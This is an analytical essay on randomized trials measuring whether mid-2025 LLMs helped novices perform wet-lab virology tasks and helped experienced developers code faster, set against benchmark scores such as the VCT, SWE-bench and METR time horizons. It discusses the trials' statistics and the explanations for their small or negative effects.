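The five tasks were pipetting (measuring out small volumes of liquid), cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), producing a virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Hong and colleagues treated cell culture, cloning and virus production as the core sequence because together they model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was safe and can't replicate unaided, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that scientists generally consider it simpler to build than influenza. Participants received goals but no instructions.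 They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

The model group could use every frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was added with about two weeks left. Hong and colleagues picked these companies because their models did best on biology benchmarks, including the VCT, so the trial directly tests the models that the proxy ranked highest. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, which might have hidden some of the models' knowledge. Participants in both groups had four hours of training in using LLMs before random assignment.

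The researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of for the control group, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 later admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusions.

Participants knew whether they had a model, but the people who judged their work did not. Two coordinators collected samples under coded names and mixed the two groups' samples together before anyone assessed them. Success mostly depended on whether laboratory measurements met set thresholds, which left little room for opinion. The statisticians wrote their analysis plan and code before learning who was in which group.

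### What the novices achieved

The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models achieved it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. If one more person with a model had succeeded and one fewer without, the ratio would have been 1.23.

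Hong and colleagues also compared the groups on each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
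| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes a ratio of 1 (no difference). Cell culture came closest to significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues had announced in advance that they would use a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit. The equivalent two-sided P value is roughly 0.1.

The cell culture result looks stronger among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In this per-protocol analysis, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). Such an analysis can mislead if people drop out for reasons connected with the treatment, because the remaining groups then differ systematically. Here the losses were nearly equal (13 people with models and 12 without), which is reassuring. A more serious worry is that the researchers tested several tasks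 without correcting for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks they had named as secondary outcomes would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, which the result would not meet.

The difference in speed is evidence that the models had a real effect on cell culture. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02), counting those who never succeeded as taking the whole trial. They also needed fewer attempts, typically three compared with four in the control group. Success, speed and number of attempts all favour the models. I would read the results differently if only one of them did, although the three measures come from the same people and are far from independent.

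Final success distinguishes poorly between groups when most people fail, so Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, from starting a task to finishing it, and counted how many people completed each one. The model group was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps, all but the last step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17.) In a statistical analysis of how far people got, the estimated probability that LLMs helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

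The "21 of 22" result is less conclusive than it sounds. Participants must complete a task's earlier steps before its later ones, so if a few more people in one group start a task, that group may well stay ahead until the end. The steps amount to four comparisons, one per task, and the same participants appear in all four. On the pre-registered milestones, one partial success per task, the model group did better on three and almost exactly the same on virus production, with no significant difference on any.

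SecureBio had anticipated the objection that a novice wouldn't know enough to ask the sort of question the VCT contains. It replied that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves could bring a beginner to the point where expert troubleshooting becomes useful. The trial's step counts offer some support for the idea that beginners can reach that point, because people with models did seem to get further into the work. But there is little sign that they then got past the hardest parts.

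### The pooled estimate

Because there were so few successes on the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one Bayesian model. The model used results from the other tasks to inform the estimate for each one, and it accounted for differences in participants' ability. For a "typical" task of this kind, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The estimated probability that LLMs helped at all was 85.5%, which leaves about one chance in seven that they made no difference or did harm.

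This pooled estimate is probably the best single summary of the trial, but it deserves less weight than a planned result because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. Other versions of the statistical model did give similar estimates. The estimate also averages across tasks with very different room for improvement. More than three-quarters of the control group succeeded at pipetting, so the ratio for that task would have been only 1.29 even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded.

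The laboratory trial's estimate is much smaller than the gain on written questions. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with LLMs of the same generation gave about 3.5 times as many correct answers as novices without LLMs. The two trials had different participants and tasks, and the control group's near-chance scores inflate the written test's ratio, but 3.5 is still well above the top of the laboratory trial's interval. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers that uplift may be substantially greater for digital work than for physical laboratory work.

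### A trial planned for more success

Active Site recruited about as many people as it had planned to. The trial ended up short of statistical power because far fewer of them succeeded than the planners had assumed:

| Task | Assumed: internet only, then with models | Observed: internet only, then with models |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53%, 58% | 55.3%, 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5%, 85.5% | 18.4%, 15.6% |
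| Virus production | 42%, 63% | 11.8%, 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8%, 40.4% | 6.6%, 5.2% |

The 18.8% came from multiplying a chain of steps. If success at each task were independent, the control group's rate would be

0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42 = 0.13

The planners also assumed that people who did well at cell culture would tend to do well at virus production (a correlation of 0.40), which raised the figure from 13% to 18.8%. They needed about 75 people per group to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% with 90% power.

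The forecasters predicted almost exactly how well novices would do at cell culture without a model. The biggest surprise was cloning, which they had expected to be the easiest core task and the one where models would help most, with a gain of 27 percentage points. The group with models did slightly worse at it than the group without.

Multiplying the observed control rates in the same way gives 1.2%, or about one of the 76 people in the control group, but five reached the primary endpoint. Those who succeeded at one task evidently often succeeded at the others, partly because the rules allowed only participants who had managed to maintain cells to attempt virus production. The result on the primary endpoint therefore depended on a few capable people in each group.

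Hong and colleagues calculated that, at these success rates, the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. From a starting rate of 6.6%, those odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17%. So if models had nearly doubled the success rate, the trial would still have missed the effect about two times in three. An 80% chance of detecting it would require more than 300 people per group.

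The trial rules out the effect its planners assumed when measured in percentage points, but not when measured as a ratio. They assumed rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which give a gain of 21.6 points and a ratio of 2.15. The 95% interval for the actual difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 points, so the assumed gain is well outside it. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes 2.15.

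Which scale matters depends on the question. If it is whether a mid-2025 model could enable an ordinary novice to complete this work in eight weeks, the answer is no for nearly everyone. Of the 77 people with models, 73 failed, and the 95% interval for their success rate runs from about 2% to 13%. The trial provides almost no evidence on whether models increase the number of novices who succeed beyond the few who would anyway, and a doubling would matter a great deal if millions of people had access.

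The trial is evidence against reading high VCT scores as a sign of large gains for beginners, though it can't refute the scores themselves. Both the trial's planners and outside forecasters expected larger gains than it found.

### What the trial leaves out

Some features of the design made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. Participants never had to combine the tasks into one project, and the cloning task was simpler than cloning usually is. Hong and colleagues warn that success in the study does not show that a person could set up a laboratory or finish a real project.

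Other features made the work harder than it would be outside the study. Participants could not ask another person for help, study the tasks at home or continue after eight weeks, all of which a determined person could do. These limits applied to both groups, so it is difficult to say how they affected the uplift. More time might have let people with models turn their early progress into finished work, or it might have let the control group catch up.

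The success rate for virus production depends heavily on the threshold used. After the trial, the researchers lowered the threshold to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They didn't yet know who had been in which group, so they can't have chosen the new threshold to favour either one. More people then met the criterion for success (14 with models and 9 without) than the intermediate milestone (10 in each group), which used a different measurement.

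The results apply to chatbots from mid-2025 and to users with four hours of training. The models were not connected to specialised biology software or laboratory automation, and Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

### The Los Alamos pilot, and the wait for a second trial

Before Active Site's results appeared, the only public laboratory studies of this kind were short or had ten participants or fewer. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran one with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that five had only the internet and the other five also had ChatGPT o1. Each person had two attempts at getting bacteria to make a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days.

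On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. After two attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three without had finished, and a laboratory analysis found the protein in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without. The researchers gave brief expert help to anyone who was stuck, so the results don't show how novices would do without it.

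The pilot's observations are more useful than its counts. An earlier version of the study used a ChatGPT model with vision and voice, which kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers saw less of this with o1, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Another problem with the pilot was that most of the control group eventually finished, which left little room for a model to help. The Los Alamos researchers recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. Active Site's task came close to that, but its trial had the opposite problem, because when hardly anyone succeeds even with AI, 150 people are too few to distinguish a useful model from a useless one. Counting intermediate steps, which both teams favour, partly solves this.

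The Los Alamos researchers also suggest reversing the usual order of benchmarks and trials by first running a large trial to identify when AI makes a difference to novices, then turning those moments into test questions for every new model. A benchmark built this way would at least start from evidence about what helps people.

No wet-lab trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published, though Active Site says it intends to repeat its study. The closest study so far, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), reanalysed the 2025 transcripts and found that newer models gave more accurate advice, but nobody followed that advice in a laboratory. The best VCT scores have risen by more than ten points since o3's, but it is unknown whether this has helped novices.

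### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Some critics think even a larger trial of novices would answer the wrong question. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more for catastrophic risk and will come first. A trained biologist needs less help to become dangerous than a beginner does, so AI may have been making experts dangerous for some time before a trial detects a large effect on beginners. The post recommends that future studies use realistic attackers and scenarios.

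This is a good reason not to be reassured by Active Site's null result. Anthropic's trials found that PhD-level biologists wrote considerably better plans with a model, but there seems to be no public wet-lab trial of whether trained people also do better lab work with one. In Active Site's trial, prior experience made no significant difference to how much models helped with cell culture, and if anything the more experienced participants gained less. But the trial can't fill this gap, because 84% of its participants were in the bottom third of the experience scale.

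The case for testing novices is that there are many of them and an attack might need little skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a safeguard. Results from Active Site's control group give this some support. Without AI, more than half of these beginners learned to keep cells alive, and five completed the whole core sequence.

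A small improvement among many novices can produce more capable people than a large improvement among a few specialists. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 10,000 trained specialists, half of whom could already complete some dangerous procedure, and 10 million people with the education of Active Site's participants. A model that enabled all the remaining specialists to do it would add 5,000 capable people, while a rise of one percentage point in the novices' success rate would add 100,000. Very few people in either group would ever want to try, and fewer still would have a laboratory, but a trial of 153 people is far too small to detect a one-point rise.

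Many experts would succeed at Active Site's tasks without a model, as most of the Los Alamos control group eventually did at its own tasks. A trial of experts would therefore have to measure speed or errors, or use tasks that are hard even for specialists. The trial becomes more dangerous to run as those tasks get harder and more realistic.

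## Why did the laboratory trial fall short of the test scores?

Few novices in the Active Site trial finished the work, and those with models did hardly better than those without. Active Site attributes the low success rates to hard tasks, a short timetable and inexperienced participants. Both groups faced these conditions, though, so they don't explain why the models helped so little. Chance may be part of the reason, because the trial was so small that it could have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. Researchers have also pointed to the need for hands-on skill, users who didn't get all the useful information the models could have given, wrong advice from the models, and test questions unlike the ones novices ask. More than one of these explanations could be true.

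### Skills that text cannot teach

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which many biologists regard as the main barrier for amateurs. If this explains the trial's shortfall, models should have helped more with tasks that people can do at a screen than with tasks that require manual skill and visual judgment.

The trial's results were nearly the reverse. Keeping cells alive requires sterile handling and the ability to tell whether cells look healthy, which trainees traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the control group succeeded without a mentor or a model, and the models' clearest benefit was on this task. The models showed no benefit on molecular cloning, which involves much more desk work. Hong and colleagues describe the control group's success rate at cell culture as much higher than anticipated, although it was close to the rate they had assumed when planning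 the trial.

The participants' opinions fit the tacit-knowledge explanation better. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique better than text does. The comparison slightly disadvantages the LLMs, because participants could divide their use among products from three companies, while YouTube is a single site.

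The popularity of YouTube suggests another reason for the small uplift. Both groups could watch the videos, so the control group also learned what they taught about handling cells, and a model had less to add. If so, beginners do need hands-on skill, but many can learn it for free without AI.

### Knowledge that users did not draw out

Most questions in the Virology Capabilities Test come with an image, but 40% of the people given models in the trial never uploaded one, so they didn't benefit from the models' skill with images. People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some used almost no tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), while the heaviest user used 1.4 million over the eight weeks.

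Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between heavier use and success in cell culture, though one might expect heavier users to have done better if users were the bottleneck. The odds ratio was 1.39 for heavier use (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for uploading more images (95% interval 0.59 to 1.52). They interpret the results as evidence against a simple relationship in which more use brings more success.

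This is weak evidence against the elicitation explanation. The first interval is consistent with a large benefit. Participants also chose how much help to ask for, and those whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask, which could hide a real benefit. Too few people succeeded at the later tasks to repeat the check there, and cell culture was the task for which participants could most easily get good step-by-step instructions. The number of prompts is also a poor measure of their quality, since a dozen vague requests may help less than one that includes the right details.

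The trial of written biology questions provides better evidence, because models working alone often outscored novices using them. But a user can fail to benefit from a model's knowledge by asking badly or by not recognising a good answer, and practice in writing prompts would mainly fix the first problem.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models came to believe that the models were helping them less, while participants without models became more convinced that one would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire, so harder work doesn't explain the difference. Hong and colleagues attribute it to limitations of the models. The difference is equally consistent with users asking poor questions and with users asking reasonable questions but getting bad answers.

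Hong and colleagues suggest giving participants in future studies more than four hours of training. Righetti notes in his post for METR that it is still unclear how to teach novices to get the best from a new model.

### Wrong advice

Righetti also asked how anyone could search hundreds of pages of conversation for the places where a model had given wrong advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published an attempt to do this. They used the trial's records to reconstruct what participants did and when, and analysed the participants' conversations with the models.

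The team began with a part of molecular cloning that requires no laboratory skill. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. Anyone who chose wrongly would fail, however skilled they were at the bench. The team expected models to give correct advice here if given enough context, and participants' lab notebooks made the choices fairly easy to check.

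The original coding of this step had made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the coding counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to make the right products, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, and the correct ones were only some of them. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked up what each person had actually used in their last attempt:

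| Outcome of the cloning task, model group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method, but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 ended with a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% under the original coding. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate of success at the hands-on step, because people who chose the wrong pieces might also have made mistakes in the lab.

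A notebook records what someone used but not why they chose it, so the evidence implicating the models comes from people's conversations with them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

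The recount covers only the group with models. The control group chose from the same 17 pieces, and 18% of its members succeeded at the whole task, slightly more than in the model group. Without a recount of the control group's choices, nobody can tell whether the models led people into errors or only failed to prevent errors that beginners make anyway. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the lenient coding that the new analysis gives reason to doubt.

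One can still estimate roughly how much the bad plans cost. Suppose a better model had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded:

60 × 12/29 ≈ 25 people

That is 32% of the model group, 14 points above the control group. The trial's planners assumed a gain of 27 points for cloning, about twice as large. A trial of the same size would detect a 14-point gain only a little more than half the time. The true figure could be lower if the people with bad plans were also worse at lab work. It could be higher if a better model also helped with the lab work and got the 17 people who never requested materials to start. On these numbers, wrong advice explains much of the shortfall in cloning, but hands-on work would still stop many people who had a good plan.

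SecureBio has a stake in the result because it built the Virology Capabilities Test and published the essay that calls the tacit-knowledge barrier a myth. But the count from the notebooks is less open to bias than a judgement about the quality of advice would be.

### Expert questions and clean data

A model that does very well on a test can still answer novices poorly, because novices ask different questions. Experts wrote the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, and they used technical terms and knew which details mattered. Hong and colleagues point out that people nevertheless treat the scores as predictions of how useful a model will be to novices, who may not know what to mention, what to ask next or when an answer is incomplete.

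If this explanation is right, the same model should do worse when the same request is badly worded. Rodriguez and colleagues found this pattern in the mid-2025 models, which were much less robust to low-quality prompts than 2026 models. If so, asking badly and getting wrong advice are partly the same problem, because a vague request that led to a wrong answer in 2025 might get a correct one from a newer model.

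Benchmark developers have started to use messier material. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which an AI agent has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks may leave out if they rely on figures that scientists selected for publication. This criticism applies less to the Virology Capabilities Test, whose authors drew on problems from their own laboratories. OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

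*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is a different test from LAB-Bench, goes further by giving the agent no hint about which evidence matters. Its 20 tasks come from a laboratory's records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and has to commit to the next step. Each task has 20 to 22 yes-or-no marking criteria, based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The lowest-scoring of the five agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash, met 18.4%.

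These agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Reilly and colleagues also gave the agents one-sentence hints and concluded from the results that the agents already had the necessary knowledge. An expert might supply such a hint without noticing, but a novice usually couldn't. That would help explain why a model can score highly on questions from virologists and still be a poor guide for a beginner.

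The scores should be read with some caution because each agent attempted each task only once. The developers also reworked any task that a model passed too easily, which lowers the scores, and the laboratory's decision may not have been the only good one. A score of 41% therefore doesn't contradict scores of 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Both new benchmarks also give a model professional data with no novice involved, so they test it on clean inputs more than on vague questions.

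### Would newer models close the gap?

Newer models should help most where wrong advice was the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the 2025 conversations. Handling vague requests better should help too, especially if a model prompts the user for the missing details.

Newer models would help less with the other causes. A model that reads images better doesn't help someone who never uploads one, although training, experience or a better interface might lead them to do so. Better text can't replace practice at the bench either, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may need tools that demonstrate techniques, such as augmented reality. Even a perfect model can add little where free videos already teach most beginners what they need.

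Trained scientists report a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These are self-reports from online panels that may over-represent frequent AI users, and professionals differ from novices. But the results suggest that physical work remains slow even for people who know how to judge a model's advice.

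Newer models give better advice on the 2025 requests, but this is also a proxy result, because nobody acted on the new advice. The people who made those requests were responding to an older model's answers, and different answers would have led them to ask different follow-up questions. The analysis also started with a step that suits models unusually well, because the right answer depends on information that a user can paste into a chat.

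A new trial could distinguish between these explanations by randomly giving novices a 2025 model, a 2026 model or only the internet, and recording both their plans and their success in the laboratory. If wrong advice was the main problem, the 2026 group should choose the right DNA far more often and finish cloning more often as a result. If lack of hands-on skill was the main problem, their plans would improve but most would still fail.

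## Why were experienced developers slower with AI in 2025 when coding scores were rising?

Active Site's novices had little experience to check a model's advice against. In early 2025, by contrast, METR ran a trial with software developers working on projects they had known for years.

### What the coding scores showed

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark of the time, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each one, the model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before a human developer fixed it, then writes its own fix. The model gets credit if its code passes the tests that came with the human's fix, so no person has to read the code. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), leading models passed about 70–75% of the problems by August 2025. Most of the models in METR's trial were a few months older.

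METR had also developed its own measure, the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed human experts on tasks of very different lengths, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve for how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%, not how long the model runs. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about an hour.

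In February 2026, OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. By May, METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, which is about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that a developer can safely hand the model an hour's work. With T for the task's length and H for the horizon, METR's curve amounts to

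odds of success = (H / T)^b

A task as long as the horizon has odds of 1, or a 50% chance of success. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 1.4. The tasks in METR's trial took two hours on average, and at that length the formula gives a 26% chance of success. So METR's own proxy implied that the model, working alone, would usually fail at such tasks. The estimate is rough because METR's data had few tasks that long; *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours.

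### How the trial worked

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, including scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

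Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work they wanted to do anyway, and tried to break up anything that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, usually with a simulated coin flip, whether the developer could use AI on each task. On 136 of the completed tasks, developers could use any AI tool, or none, and on the other 110 they had to work without generative AI.

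Most of the developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best models available. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, software engineer Goedecke counts this as a strength because many studies test outdated models.

The researchers fixed the list of tasks in advance, so developers couldn't look more productive by writing longer code or splitting their work into more pieces. That could happen in earlier field studies that counted lines of code or submitted changes.

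The developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for but not time spent waiting for the review. Self-reports could be biased, so Becker and colleagues checked them against screen recordings. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recorded time and 24% by reported time.

To estimate the effect, they used a regression on the logarithm of time:

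log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining random variation. Including the forecast adjusts for some tasks being harder than others. Because the equation uses logarithms, β becomes a ratio of times when one takes its exponential, and the estimate was

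exp(β) = 1.19

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference in average times was 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder (developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others). Developers and outside experts had expected AI to save time, so the benchmark scores, at least as they read them, wrongly predicted a speedup.

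The lower end of the interval is close to zero, and an interval only about a tenth wider would include zero. The interval became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues resampled developers as well as tasks. METR (2025) considered the slowdown less statistically robust than the finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

### Where the time went

The developers didn't have to use AI, so it is odd that having the option made them slower. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on the other ten.

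One of the five was over-optimism. The developers expected AI to save time and still thought afterwards that it had, so they had little reason to stop using it. This explains why they kept using AI, but not why it slowed them down.

The best evidence on why the developers were slower concerns the AI's unreliable output. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one reported wasting at least an hour on a problem with AI before starting again without it. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. In the recordings, they spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it, or about 11 minutes and 5 minutes of a 119-minute task. They also spent time writing prompts, but a smaller share of their time writing code and looking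 things up than when they worked without AI. The time figures may not be typical of longer tasks, since the researchers prioritized labelling shorter recordings.

Familiarity with the code also mattered. Developers slowed down more on tasks they rated themselves experienced at and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. One developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) thought AI had saved three hours. Becker and colleagues call this evidence moderate. They collected the ratings for only the later half of the tasks, and the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

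The evidence for the remaining two factors is mainly developers' own reports. They said that AI performed badly on large, complex projects and sometimes edited unrelated parts of a file. They also said it lacked maintainers' undocumented knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line has to stay to support older data. This resembles the tacit knowledge of laboratory work, except that here the users had it and the model didn't. Becker and colleagues also point to a trial by Peng and colleagues that found a 56% speedup when people built a basic web server. That project was small and new, but the participants also had less relevant experience, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of project size.

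One participant's experience shows how these problems combined. The maintainer of jsdom, a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, asked an agent to write large numbers of tests. The agent kept ignoring the conventions in neighbouring files, so the maintainer had to check its work and refine the prompt until it produced three or four good tests in a row. Then it went wrong again. The maintainer found repetitive work more engaging this way, but not faster. One task with AI took more than four hours instead of the expected 30 minutes. A single case is weak evidence, though, because forecasts were badly wrong in both directions, with and without AI.

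### Did the trial understate what AI can do?

METR's researchers have considered three ways to reconcile the slowdown with the rising scores. The trial may understate how much AI helps, the benchmarks may overstate it, or both may be accurate for different tasks and users.

One objection to the trial is that it included only 16 developers. The 246 randomized tasks give a fair estimate for them, but a different 16 might have had a different result. In the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) accepted that a small study should change people's views only modestly.

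Critics also point to the participants' inexperience with Cursor, which 56% had never used before the trial. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, suggested that AI tools take much longer to learn than people expect, and that the trial measured developers who were still learning. Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead authors, replied that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with similar or less experience with their tools, and that more than 90% of the developers had already used language models. He also said that heavy AI users might get worse at working without AI, which would make the tools look better than they are.

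The trial's data give little support to the learning explanation. Developers with and without earlier Cursor experience slowed down by similar amounts, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made no meaningful difference to the result. The one developer with more than 50 hours on Cursor did work faster with AI, by roughly 25%. But a second developer later reported having had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial, and adding their tasks brought the estimated effect for experienced users to about zero. Two people are too few to show what hundreds of hours of practice would do, and Rush agreed that the study doesn't address this.

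Developers were paid by the hour, which may have weakened their incentive to finish quickly. Because they were paid this way both with and without AI, it would bias the result only if they dawdled more when they had AI, and Becker saw no convincing sign of that in the recordings. The trial might also have missed extra work that AI made possible, since developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use it. But that difference wasn't statistically significant, more code isn't necessarily more useful, and developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others.

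Finally, people who rely heavily on AI may have declined to join a trial in which they couldn't use it on half their tasks. Becker and colleagues couldn't rule this out.

These problems could easily account for a few percentage points. A real saving of 20% is much harder to reconcile with the trial:

1.19 / 0.80 = 1.49

If AI greatly helped these 16 developers, flaws in the trial must have inflated their times with AI by almost half, or by more than a quarter even at the lower end of the interval. A selection effect could hide a large benefit to other people, but it couldn't make a large benefit to these developers look like a slowdown.

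### Success alone and time saved

To find out whether the benchmarks were at fault, METR gave 18 issues from two of the trial's projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone. Its code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). The horizon formula also gives 38% for a task that takes 1.3 hours, the average time the original developers had spent on each of these. The match is partly luck, given the wide margin, but it suggests that the time horizon was a reasonable guide to how often the model would pass tests on real projects.

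However, code that passes its tests can still take time to fix. METR reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to use. It estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix an attempt that had passed.

A simple calculation shows what this means for a developer. Let p be the chance that an attempt passes, T the time to do the task by hand, r the time to repair a passing attempt, and c the time spent on every task prompting, waiting and checking. If the developer throws away failed attempts and does those tasks by hand,

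time saved per task = p × (T − r) − c

In METR's figures, a task takes 78 minutes without AI, and the model's code passes 38% of the time but still needs 26 minutes of work when it does. That saves an average of 0.38 × (78 − 26), or about 20 minutes per task, before subtracting the time spent prompting, waiting and checking. A 19% slowdown on a 78-minute task is about 15 minutes, so those steps would have taken about 35 minutes. If a better model passed twice as often and nothing else changed, the developer would save about 5 minutes overall. AI can therefore keep slowing developers down through a long run of rising scores.

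In real use, developers often worked alongside the AI and could keep parts of a failed attempt. METR estimated that repairing each of the AI's attempts, including failed ones, would take 42 minutes on average. If developers had managed that, they would have saved 36 minutes per task, before subtracting time spent prompting, waiting and checking. But METR calls these estimates very rough. Its reviewers could also compare each attempt with the human's finished solution, while a developer starting a new task has to find the faults without one.

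The amount of checking depends on how reliable the model is. Becker suggests that models might have to be right 95–99% of the time before developers could accept their code without much checking. By the formula above, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would reach 95% only on tasks that take humans about six minutes. This figure is doubtful, because the formula assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take humans longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption and analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI working alone hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

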